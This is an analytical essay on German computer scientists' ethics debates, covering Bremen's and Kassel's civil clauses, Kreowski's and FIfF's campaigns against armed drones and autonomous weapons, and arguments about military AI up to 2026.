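The GI first drew up ethical guidelines in 1994, revised them in 2004 and replaced them in June 2018, according to an anniversary brochure by the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2019). They are meant to guide the professional conduct of GI members and anyone else who designs, makes, runs or uses IT systems.

The guidelines have twelve articles. Federrath (2025) showed their headings to first-year students in Hamburg in _Zur Verantwortung von Informatiker*innen_. The headings include competence, working conditions, research, moral courage and social responsibility, but none mentions military work. One likely reason is that the GI's roughly 20,000 individual and 250 corporate members would hardly agree on a rule against it. Anyone who wants to apply the guidelines to a weapons project has to start from general duties.

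Hannes Federrath, who gave the lecture, was the GI's president in 2019. In the brochure he warned that ethical guidelines must not become a fig leaf, and he wanted computer scientists to take a clear stand when people develop or use their technology wrongly. In Hamburg he made drone warfare one of four main topics. He explained how a drone can imitate a mobile phone mast, make a phone connect to it and locate the phone from the direction of the signal. He put a tick beside remote reconnaissance and a question mark beside remote killing.

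FIfF's responsibility was political, and it relied on persuasion because it could not forbid anyone anything. It also considered the situation of computer scientists in the arms industry. The magazine issue with Kreowski's 2009 letter included an article by Michael Ahlmann on how they might deal with their position. A university can go further than either association because it decides which chairs to create and which contracts to sign.

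### Bremen's civil clause

Kreowski's university was the first in Germany to adopt a civil clause. On 14 May 1986, five months before his Berlin lecture, its Academic Senate rejected any part in research with military uses or aims. It also called on members of the university to turn down topics and money that "can serve" armaments, as quoted in *Bestehende Zivilklauseln* by Hochschulen für den Frieden. The clause arose from a dispute with the state government, which wanted the university to take up space research. Members of the Senate suspected military purposes and agreed only on condition that the clause was adopted, according to a booklet by the student union, AStA Uni Bremen (2014).

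If the military ends up using nearly every promising method, as Kreowski argued that autumn, the words "can serve" cover most of computer science. In 1991 the Academic Senate added a rule that was easier to apply. New appointees were to do no military research at Bremen and should not come from that field.

Neither resolution kept military research out of the university. Grüne Bremen's *Ein Signal für den globalen Frieden*, a motion from the Greens' youth organisation, says that after press reports and public pressure, the university's leadership had to admit to at least a dozen cases of arms research between 2003 and 2011. Students also objected to a ten-year chair in space research that the university had set up with the founders of the space company OHB (AStA Uni Bremen flyer, 2010).

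After months of argument, the Academic Senate confirmed the clause on 25 January 2012. Eighteen of its 22 members voted in favour, three abstained, and the representative of the Christian Democratic students voted against, according to AStA Uni Bremen's *AStA begrüßt Entscheidung im Akademischen Senat zum Erhalt der Zivilklausel* (2012). The student union reported that the original 1986 version had survived. The English text published by the University of Bremen is softer on one point, since topics and funds that may serve armaments are now "to be put up for discussion and where need be rejected". But the Academic Senate also made the commitment to peace and to solely civilian objectives part of the university's guiding principles. In FIfF's magazine, Streibl's *Bremer Universität bestätigt Zivilklausel* (2012) welcomed the vote as an important signal for responsibility in science.

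In June 2012 the state parliament asked the government to examine a statutory clause, and in 2015 parliament added one to Bremen's higher education law. Universities in the state must now pursue exclusively "peaceful purposes" in research, teaching and study. "Peaceful" is a broader term than "civilian". Critics complained in FIfF-Kommunikation (2020) that Bremen still had no effective procedure for enforcing the clause. They cited the Hochschule Bremen, a separate university of applied sciences, which worked with the Bundeswehr on a computing degree for women. The Hochschule saw no conflict with the law because, it said, the Bundeswehr pursued only peaceful aims.

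Humanistische Union's *Kriegsrelevante Forschung an deutschen Universitäten* reports that 14 German universities adopted civil clauses in the years leading up to the end of 2013, and that the Pentagon was paying for research at some universities that had one.

### The dispute in 2026

Opponents of civil clauses argue first that academic freedom should let scholars choose their own subjects, rather than have a committee majority choose for them. This objection is strongest against a law that binds every university in a state. It is weaker against Bremen's original resolution, in which the Academic Senate asked members to refuse military money but imposed no penalty. Universities also exercise their autonomy whether they adopt a clause or drop one.

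A further argument is that if a democracy may defend itself, a public university has no obvious right to withhold its knowledge, and that Russia's war against Ukraine has made the need for defence more pressing. Nina Blasse, who campaigned for the clause at the University of Kassel, replied in Zivile Uni Kassel's *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026) that a purely military focus narrows people's understanding of security and hides humanitarian ways of resolving conflicts. Her reply supports peace research but does not show that defence research is wrong. A more practical reply is that the state can place its contracts elsewhere, as it mostly did according to Gruber's figures, but this also suggests that a clause does little to slow armament.

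The objection closest to Kreowski's own thinking is that nobody can separate civilian from military research any more. FIfF's members had said the same for decades, but for the opposite purpose. Meyer-Ebrecht (2015) wrote in *Rüstung und Informatik* that the separation had always been an illusion in computing research, although six years earlier he had remembered it as clearer in the 1980s. He added that graduates could hardly foresee whether a job would keep them away from armaments. Stefan Stache, a trade-union representative on Kassel's senate, granted in the same press release that armies can use civilian goods. But he held that research should be judged by its purpose, which people can still identify, and this test has the same limits as a rule about clients.

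Kassel's clause had required research and teaching to serve civilian purposes and peaceful goals. The senate postponed a decision in July 2026, as students and a trade union warned that arms companies were gaining influence, according to n-tv's *Uni Kassel ringt um Zivilklausel* (2026). Under the new draft, the university would no longer expressly exclude military research. Instead, Hog (2026) reported in *Zivilklauseln unter Druck*, it would encourage researchers to contribute to peaceful coexistence and to be aware of how hard it is to tell civilian from potentially military uses. This is close to the self-reflection that Bernhardt, Genrich and Ruhmann had asked for, but it would not require researchers to answer to anyone.

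The campaigners reported that 82 per cent of students voting in a ballot wanted to keep the old clause, and that hundreds of employees, including nearly 50 professors, had signed a petition for it. Zivile Uni Kassel's *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel* (2026) proposed an elected ethics commission whose decisions would bind the university, which would have supplied the enforcement that Bremen lacked. The senate nevertheless voted for the change on 4 November, as dpa-AFX's *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026) reported, and students occupied the university in protest. One senator, the engineering professor Stephan Theobald, defended the decision in Universität Kassel's podcast *Zivilklausel*, stressing academic freedom and university autonomy.

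The dispute reached Bremen a month later, on 3 December 2026, when the Christian Democrats and the liberal FDP announced that they would take legal action against the clause, according to Böhm (2026), in *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen*. The state's science minister, Henrike Müller of the Greens, who had tabled the motion that put the clause into the law, also wants to abolish it.

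## From armed drones to military AI, 2010 to 2026

Kreowski kept writing about weapons after he gave up the chair, and in November 2011 FIfF's members elected him to the board as an ordinary member. At that year's conference in Munich, a workshop on killer robots and cyberwar was so crowded that the organisers almost had to close it. The next issue of FIfF-Kommunikation, *Killerroboter, Cyberwar & Co* (2011), took up the same subject. In their introduction, Kreowski and Hügel presented the reprint of the 1986 lecture as evidence that the tie between computing and armaments had changed rather little. They thought the lecture might have sounded more threatening in its own time, when the weapons were nuclear and two hostile world powers faced each other.

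### Can a machine obey the law of war?

By 2011 the United States was using armed drones in several countries. Operators in Nevada still gave the order to fire, but military planners wanted future drones to fire without one. In *Gehören Killerroboter vor ein Kriegsgericht?*, Kreowski (2011) asked whether killer robots should then face a war crimes court.

His opponent was Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who thinks that machines with a kind of artificial conscience are possible and desirable. Arkin argued that robots don't panic and can refuse an unlawful order without fearing the consequences. Kreowski answered with the theory of computation. According to Alan Turing's thesis of 1936, a very simple idealised computer, the Turing machine, can calculate anything that any other computer can. If the thesis is right, no program can solve some problems, and for others every program that works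 would run longer than anyone can wait. In addition, programmers have almost never proved that a program solves its problem exactly. Kreowski applied each of these limits to "ethical behaviour" and wrote that he would not be amazed if it turned out to be uncomputable.

This list of possibilities proves less than he wanted. Even if no program could get every case right, a program might still make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier, and Arkin's case rests on that comparison. Arkin (2014) called the human record of lawful and ethical conduct in war questionable at best, and supported fully autonomous weapons only if they did not violate humanitarian law.

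Kreowski's other argument is better. The law of war exists only in natural language and has no unambiguous interpretation, so he thought it hopeless to turn it into a correct program. "Hopeless" is too strong now that computers handle ordinary language so well, but a weapon would also have to judge from sensor data whether a person is surrendering, or whether the likely civilian deaths are out of proportion to the military gain. Lawyers themselves disagree about such judgements, as Kreowski later pointed out, so engineers have no agreed answer to test the program against.

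He called his title question rhetorical. In his view, the commanders who use such weapons commit the crimes, and he would not acquit the developers and programmers either, "for they will know what they are doing". He wanted a ban like those on biological and chemical weapons.

### The American roadmap and the charge of war crimes

Four years later the German defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, planned to buy drones that could carry weapons. In *Unbemannte Waffensysteme*, Kreowski (2015) discussed a 160-page US Defense Department plan for unmanned systems up to 2038. The plan recommends machines for dull, dirty or dangerous work, such as watching a scene for days, entering contaminated ground or driving past snipers. Unmanned systems are also cheaper because they are smaller and less heavily armoured. Kreowski added his own reason: once one country builds such weapons, others follow, and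 the leader has to keep arming to stay ahead.

He explained the push for autonomy mainly by the wish to save on staff, since the drones still needed many people to watch the data and steer. His own summary of the roadmap suggests a military reason that this explanation leaves out. He noted that unmanned systems depend heavily on their radio links. An enemy can jam these links, but a drone that finds its target without one can keep fighting.

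He then described how armies had used armed drones over the previous ten years. If this was typical of future use, he wrote, three things followed:

1. They serve targeted killings, in which the attackers track down particular people from death lists.
2. They serve "signature strikes", in which the attackers kill people because their appearance or behaviour matches a checklist.
3. They kill many civilians, because the people on the lists are seldom alone and those who match a checklist are often civilians themselves.

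Kreowski held that these kinds of killing are war crimes, which goes further than the law. An army at war may kill an enemy fighter it has identified by name, and civilian deaths are unlawful when the army attacks civilians deliberately, fails to distinguish them from fighters or accepts deaths that are excessive relative to the military gain. His charge is strongest against signature strikes, since the law requires an army to treat people as civilians when their status is in doubt.

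The legality of the strikes also depends on whether there was a war. IALANA (2013), an association of lawyers against nuclear arms, explained that the Bush and Obama administrations considered the United States to be in an "armed conflict" with al-Qaeda, which moved counter-terrorism from the police to the armed forces. It cited a count of 48 drone strikes in Pakistan under Bush and 307 under Obama by March 2013. If critics are right that this was not a war in the legal sense, many of the killings were unlawful under human rights law and the law on murder, rather than the laws of war. In a later talk, Kreowski called the strikes legally questionable and "often" war crimes, which is easier to defend.

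In the 2015 article, he also returned to a question he had treated as settled in 1986, when he coined *zivilitärisch*. The roadmap called for research in robotics, artificial intelligence, data fusion and secure systems, and he noticed that civilian funders were generously supporting the same fields. He asked whether the military still set the direction of computing, as he believed it had from the 1950s to the 1980s, or merely used the results of a civilian field that had become independent. He left the question open, but he still hoped that computer scientists would refuse to take part wherever they could.

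### How autonomous is an autonomous weapon?

In Berlin on 13 December 2018, Kreowski criticised the use of the word "autonomous" for weapons in *Wie autonom sind sogenannte autonome Waffensysteme* (Kreowski 2018). Autonomy in Immanuel Kant's sense means that a rational being gives itself its own law, whereas a weapon carries out planning and decision procedures that people wrote for it. He accused many developers, and even more of their publicists, of ignoring this difference or deliberately blurring it.

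Kreowski had worked on technical autonomy himself. From 2004 to 2011, a large research project at Bremen studied how freight and other logistics could steer themselves, and his group supplied a mathematical model. *Autonomie in technischen Systemen* (Kreowski, 2018) describes the model, in which several units share an environment, represented as a graph, and each unit has rules for changing its part of it. A unit is autonomous if it can apply its rules whenever they fit, without the other units intervening directly, but it has no will of its own. In the same essay, Kreowski compares this idea of autonomy with the one in a NATO volume on autonomous weapons and finds them much alike, so his own research illustrates how close the civilian and military fields are.

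If the machine only follows its program, people still decide who dies, but they decide earlier, while developing the weapon. Kreowski thought this made the decision much harder to control, because a programmer can't see the street where the weapon will be used. This is his most durable point because it doesn't depend on how good the software is.

A chapter published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, reports that many international lawyers worry autonomous weapons could create a "responsibility gap" when they unlawfully harm civilians. On Kreowski's account there is no gap, since commanders and developers are to blame. But courts generally require intent for a war crime, and a programmer who wrote a general recognition routine years before the attack may have had none. Kreowski was right that people remain morally responsible, but prosecutors might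 be unable to convict any of them.

He also drew on complexity theory. Nearly all planning problems are "NP-hard", meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case exactly in reasonable time, so programs rely on rules of thumb. He said autonomous weapons would therefore kill "approximately". This argument misses the main danger, which is that a weapon misidentifies its target. NP-hardness limits the search for a perfect route or schedule, but a drone that mistakes a farmer for a fighter has too little information or interprets it wrongly, and more computing time might not help.

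On 6 May 2019 Kreowski had twenty minutes to present his views to a working group of the Bundestag's commission on artificial intelligence. He argued that existing drones were already close to autonomous (Kreowski 2019, *Ein kurzer Einblick in die Arbeit der Enquête-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*). They search for targets automatically, and he thought the information they present is so suggestive that the operator hardly decides any more. His evidence was the number of civilian deaths, which is weak because bad intelligence or a commander's indifference would also explain them. He made a stronger argument about machine learning, which needs many suitable training examples. Nobody had shown that enough of them existed for tasks such as predicting an enemy attack.

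He recommended that Germany press for an international ban and unconditionally renounce autonomous weapons itself. The Foreign Office's representative told the same meeting that the government also favoured a ban on autonomous attack weapons, but would not join the 26 states demanding one at the United Nations talks in Geneva. The representative's reason was that Germany would then lose all influence on the ban's opponents, on which Kreowski commented "Naja", roughly "Oh well".

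### Artificial intelligence goes to war

In December 2021 FIfF published a magazine issue on military AI and a dossier produced with the peace-research journal *Wissenschaft und Frieden*. According to the editorial in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Künstliche Intelligenz zieht in den Krieg* (2021), Kreowski and Aaron Lye, his frequent co-author in these years, planned and edited both. Others wrote most of the articles. Karl Hans Bläsius and Jörg Siekmann, one of the five professors who had gone to the Federal Constitutional Court in the 1980s, argued that the danger of an accidental nuclear war was as real as ever but that the public was now far less aware of it.

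In their introduction, which has the same title, Kreowski and Lye (2021) revised one part of the older history. They wrote that military money had shaped early computing, but that artificial intelligence began rather peacefully in 1956. This peaceful period ended with the Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983, which was meant to produce an assistant for fighter pilots, a battle-management system for the navy and self-driving vehicles for the army. When the initiative did not succeed, the Pentagon cut its funding. Usable systems of all three kinds now exist, and Kreowski and Lye concluded that breakthroughs usually take much longer than people expect.

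That lesson also counts against the scepticism Kreowski expressed in 2019, when he told the Bundestag that most plans for military AI, apart from autonomous weapons, looked like wishful thinking. A later article by Kreowski and Lye, in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Dienst des Militärs*, reports that a program beat a human pilot five to nil in simulated dogfights in August 2020, and that less than three years later such programs were flying a real F-16. It also describes the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a plan by Germany, France and Spain to link a new fighter jet with swarms of drones through a shared data network. The dossier had included an earlier article on FCAS by Kreowski and Lye.

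### Cyberpeace and the campaign against armed drones

FIfF's main campaign in these years, Cyberpeace, opposed cyberwar and called for a ban on cyberweapons and a peaceful internet. Kreowski promoted two kinds of local event that had worked in Bremen. A Cyberpeace café takes about two hours, with one or two talks, plenty of discussion and perhaps coffee and cake. A Cyberpeace forum takes four to six hours and adds a panel debate and several short lectures. FIfF also commissioned a five-minute film in 2017.

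After five years, Kreowski judged the campaign fairly successful in its events, publications and visibility, but admitted in *Die Cyberpeace-Kampagne des FIfF* that it had brought a ban on cyberweapons and a peaceful internet no closer. The idea did spread beyond computing. Rolf (2021) took the word "Cyberpeace" from FIfF in *Cyberwar verstehen*, a dossier for a Protestant association of conscientious objectors. From 2021 Kreowski and Lye ran a regular Cyberpeace column in the magazine. In FIfF-Kommunikation (2023), they and Margita Zallmann asked whether the campaign had a future.

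The campaign against armed drones had a more specific target, parliament's decision on whether to arm the five Heron TP drones that the Bundeswehr was leasing from Israel. FIfF and ten other organisations formed a working group that demanded unarmed Herons, an end to the European drone project, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and the closure of the American air base at Ramstein, which relays the signals for drone strikes. FIfF-Kommunikation (2019) reported that FIfF members regularly joined the monthly vigils outside the drone base at Jagel.

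In late 2020 Kreowski signed an open letter to the Bundestag on behalf of FIfF's board, objecting to armed drones. FIfF-Kommunikation printed the letter. Supporters of armed drones said that soldiers abroad needed them for protection. SWP (2013), a research institute that advises the government, had also said that precise weapons and better reconnaissance could help the Bundeswehr comply with humanitarian law. Kreowski called the protection argument threadbare because, to FIfF's knowledge, the Bundeswehr had lost no soldiers in action for ten years. This was wrong, as attackers killed German soldiers in Afghanistan in 2011 and 2013. His other objections do not depend on that claim. They include that people living under circling drones suffer constant terror and that armed drones are a step towards autonomous ones.

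A better-known appeal to the parties negotiating a new government followed on 1 November 2021. FIfF-Kommunikation's *Die Bewaffnung von Drohnen für die Bundeswehr stoppen* (2021) traces the initiative mainly to scientists at the University of Oxford and mentions several FIfF members among the first signatories. The appeal's best argument is that a single software update could make any modern armed drone fully autonomous, and no inspector could prove that the update had taken place. States can check whether a drone carries missiles, so the signatories wanted to draw the line at arming drones. In April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Bundestag's budget committee approved weapons for the Heron TP.

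### Six demands

For its fortieth anniversary in 2024, FIfF published a memorandum and invited the public to sign it. Kreowski is one of three contacts, with Hügel and Rainer Rehak. It demands:

1. control of all weapons based on information technology, through international agreements aimed at far-reaching disarmament;
2. a ban on offensive cyberweapons, meaning malicious software that destroys or disables systems, especially vital ones;
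3. a ban on lethal drones and autonomous weapons, and the rejection of any weapon for which nobody is clearly responsible;
4. a stop to the further development of military reconnaissance, surveillance, decision and support systems;
5. a moratorium on the use of artificial intelligence in military systems;
6. the classification of "targeted" killing with the help of AI as a war crime.

The bans on autonomous weapons and offensive cyberweapons are narrow enough that a government could accept both and keep an army. The sixth demand is also narrow, but it raises the same difficulty as in 2015, because it would make a killing criminal for the method used even if the target was lawful.

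The moratorium and the halt to reconnaissance and decision systems are far broader than a ban on autonomous weapons, because such a ban would leave most other military uses of AI untouched. In *Wars without LAWS*, a paper from a Bundeswehr think tank, Klaus (2022) observed that "killer robots" dominate the public's picture of military AI and looked at uses beyond them. Kreowski and Lye likewise considered battle-management systems, which the public rarely sees, at least as important as drones.

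However, stopping reconnaissance work conflicts with FIfF's original concern about false alarms. Better sensors are one way to recognise false alarms, so a general halt could preserve the faults the founders warned about. The demand would make more sense if it covered systems that select targets or recommend attacks, but not warning systems.

### The objection from Ukraine

In the 2020 letter Kreowski had told members of parliament that armed drones did not serve national defence. He expected that they would not be allowed to fly in European airspace and that elsewhere they would work only against an enemy without functioning air defence. This proved wrong in the war in Ukraine. Kreowski and Lye acknowledged that drones also matter when two armies fight, and that some are likely to get through when one side launches many at once. They concluded that an enormous arms race had begun and that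 small commercial drones fitted with explosives were beyond any control.

Someone who supports Ukraine's defence can accept all of that and draw the opposite conclusion. A country under attack by drones and missiles needs software that detects them and helps to shoot them down, often in seconds. Kreowski and Lye list the American Patriot air-defence system, which has a mode that engages incoming threats without human approval, among military AI systems, so by their description the moratorium would cover a system that protects cities.

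For this reason, regulating what a machine may do seems more workable than rejecting autonomy or AI altogether. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung chapter describes the objection that letting algorithms decide over life and death violates human dignity, but this objection applies only outside self-defence. A rule along these lines could permit automatic fire at an incoming missile and require a human decision before an attack on people. FIfF could rewrite its third demand to fit such a rule, but the moratorium would fit only if it made an exception for defence, and governments would then argue about which systems are defensive.

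The other objection is that restraint by one side helps an aggressor. FIfF's first demand avoids this by calling for international agreements, but the moratorium and the halt to development don't depend on Russia doing the same. Agreement is also unlikely. Kreowski and Lye wrote that a ban was not in sight, because Russia, the United States and many other states opposed it in the UN talks. Germany would therefore have to act alone for the demands to change anything, and it would then give up means of defence that Russia keeps.

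The peace movement replies that arming is itself the danger. An article from IMI, a German group that studies militarisation, argues that education, health care and reducing poverty secure peace better than more weapons. FIfF's memorandum calls for ceasefires and disarmament and points out that even preparing for war wastes resources and harms the climate. These are serious arguments about how to prevent the next war, but they offer little to a country that has already been invaded and whose attacker won't stop.

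A defender has more reason to heed the reply in the 2021 appeal. Its signatories warned that if a false alarm or a minor incident sets off an autonomous weapon, nobody may be able to stop the escalation. Both sides face this danger, including the one that is in the right, so even hostile governments have an interest in keeping people in charge of the decision to attack. This argument supports a limited rule between nuclear powers much better than it supports a general moratorium.

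Arms-control researchers have studied how to enforce such a rule. Reinhold, who wrote for both the 2021 issue and the dossier, argued that military use of AI was undermining existing agreements, and he expected the computer scientists who develop these weapons to help control them. This idea of responsibility differs from Kreowski's call to refuse because it requires people who know the weapons from working on them. Control is also difficult because no inspector can rule out a software update.

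### The debate in 2026

The German military debate has moved on to how to use AI. Werner (2026) asks whether AI can make the Bundeswehr fitter for war and sets out both gradual and revolutionary paths. He wrote the study, *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI?*, for the think tank that published Klaus's paper.

Rehak, now FIfF's co-chair, has questioned the way critics discuss the subject. The programme of Bits & Bäume (2026), a conference on digitalisation and sustainability, lists his talk of 6 June, "AI as moral red herring in warfare", about Lavender, an Israeli military system associated with the selection of people as targets. Rehak holds that the phrase "AI-enabled targeted killing" is completely misleading because it conceals what he sees as the actual goal of such systems, harming civilians. This is an accusation about intent, which can't be proved from the technology alone. If he is right,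 a moratorium on AI would remove a tool and a pretext for harming civilians but wouldn't end the policy of doing so.

Kreowski was still campaigning that autumn. On 31 October 2026 he co-moderated a session on Cyberpeace.
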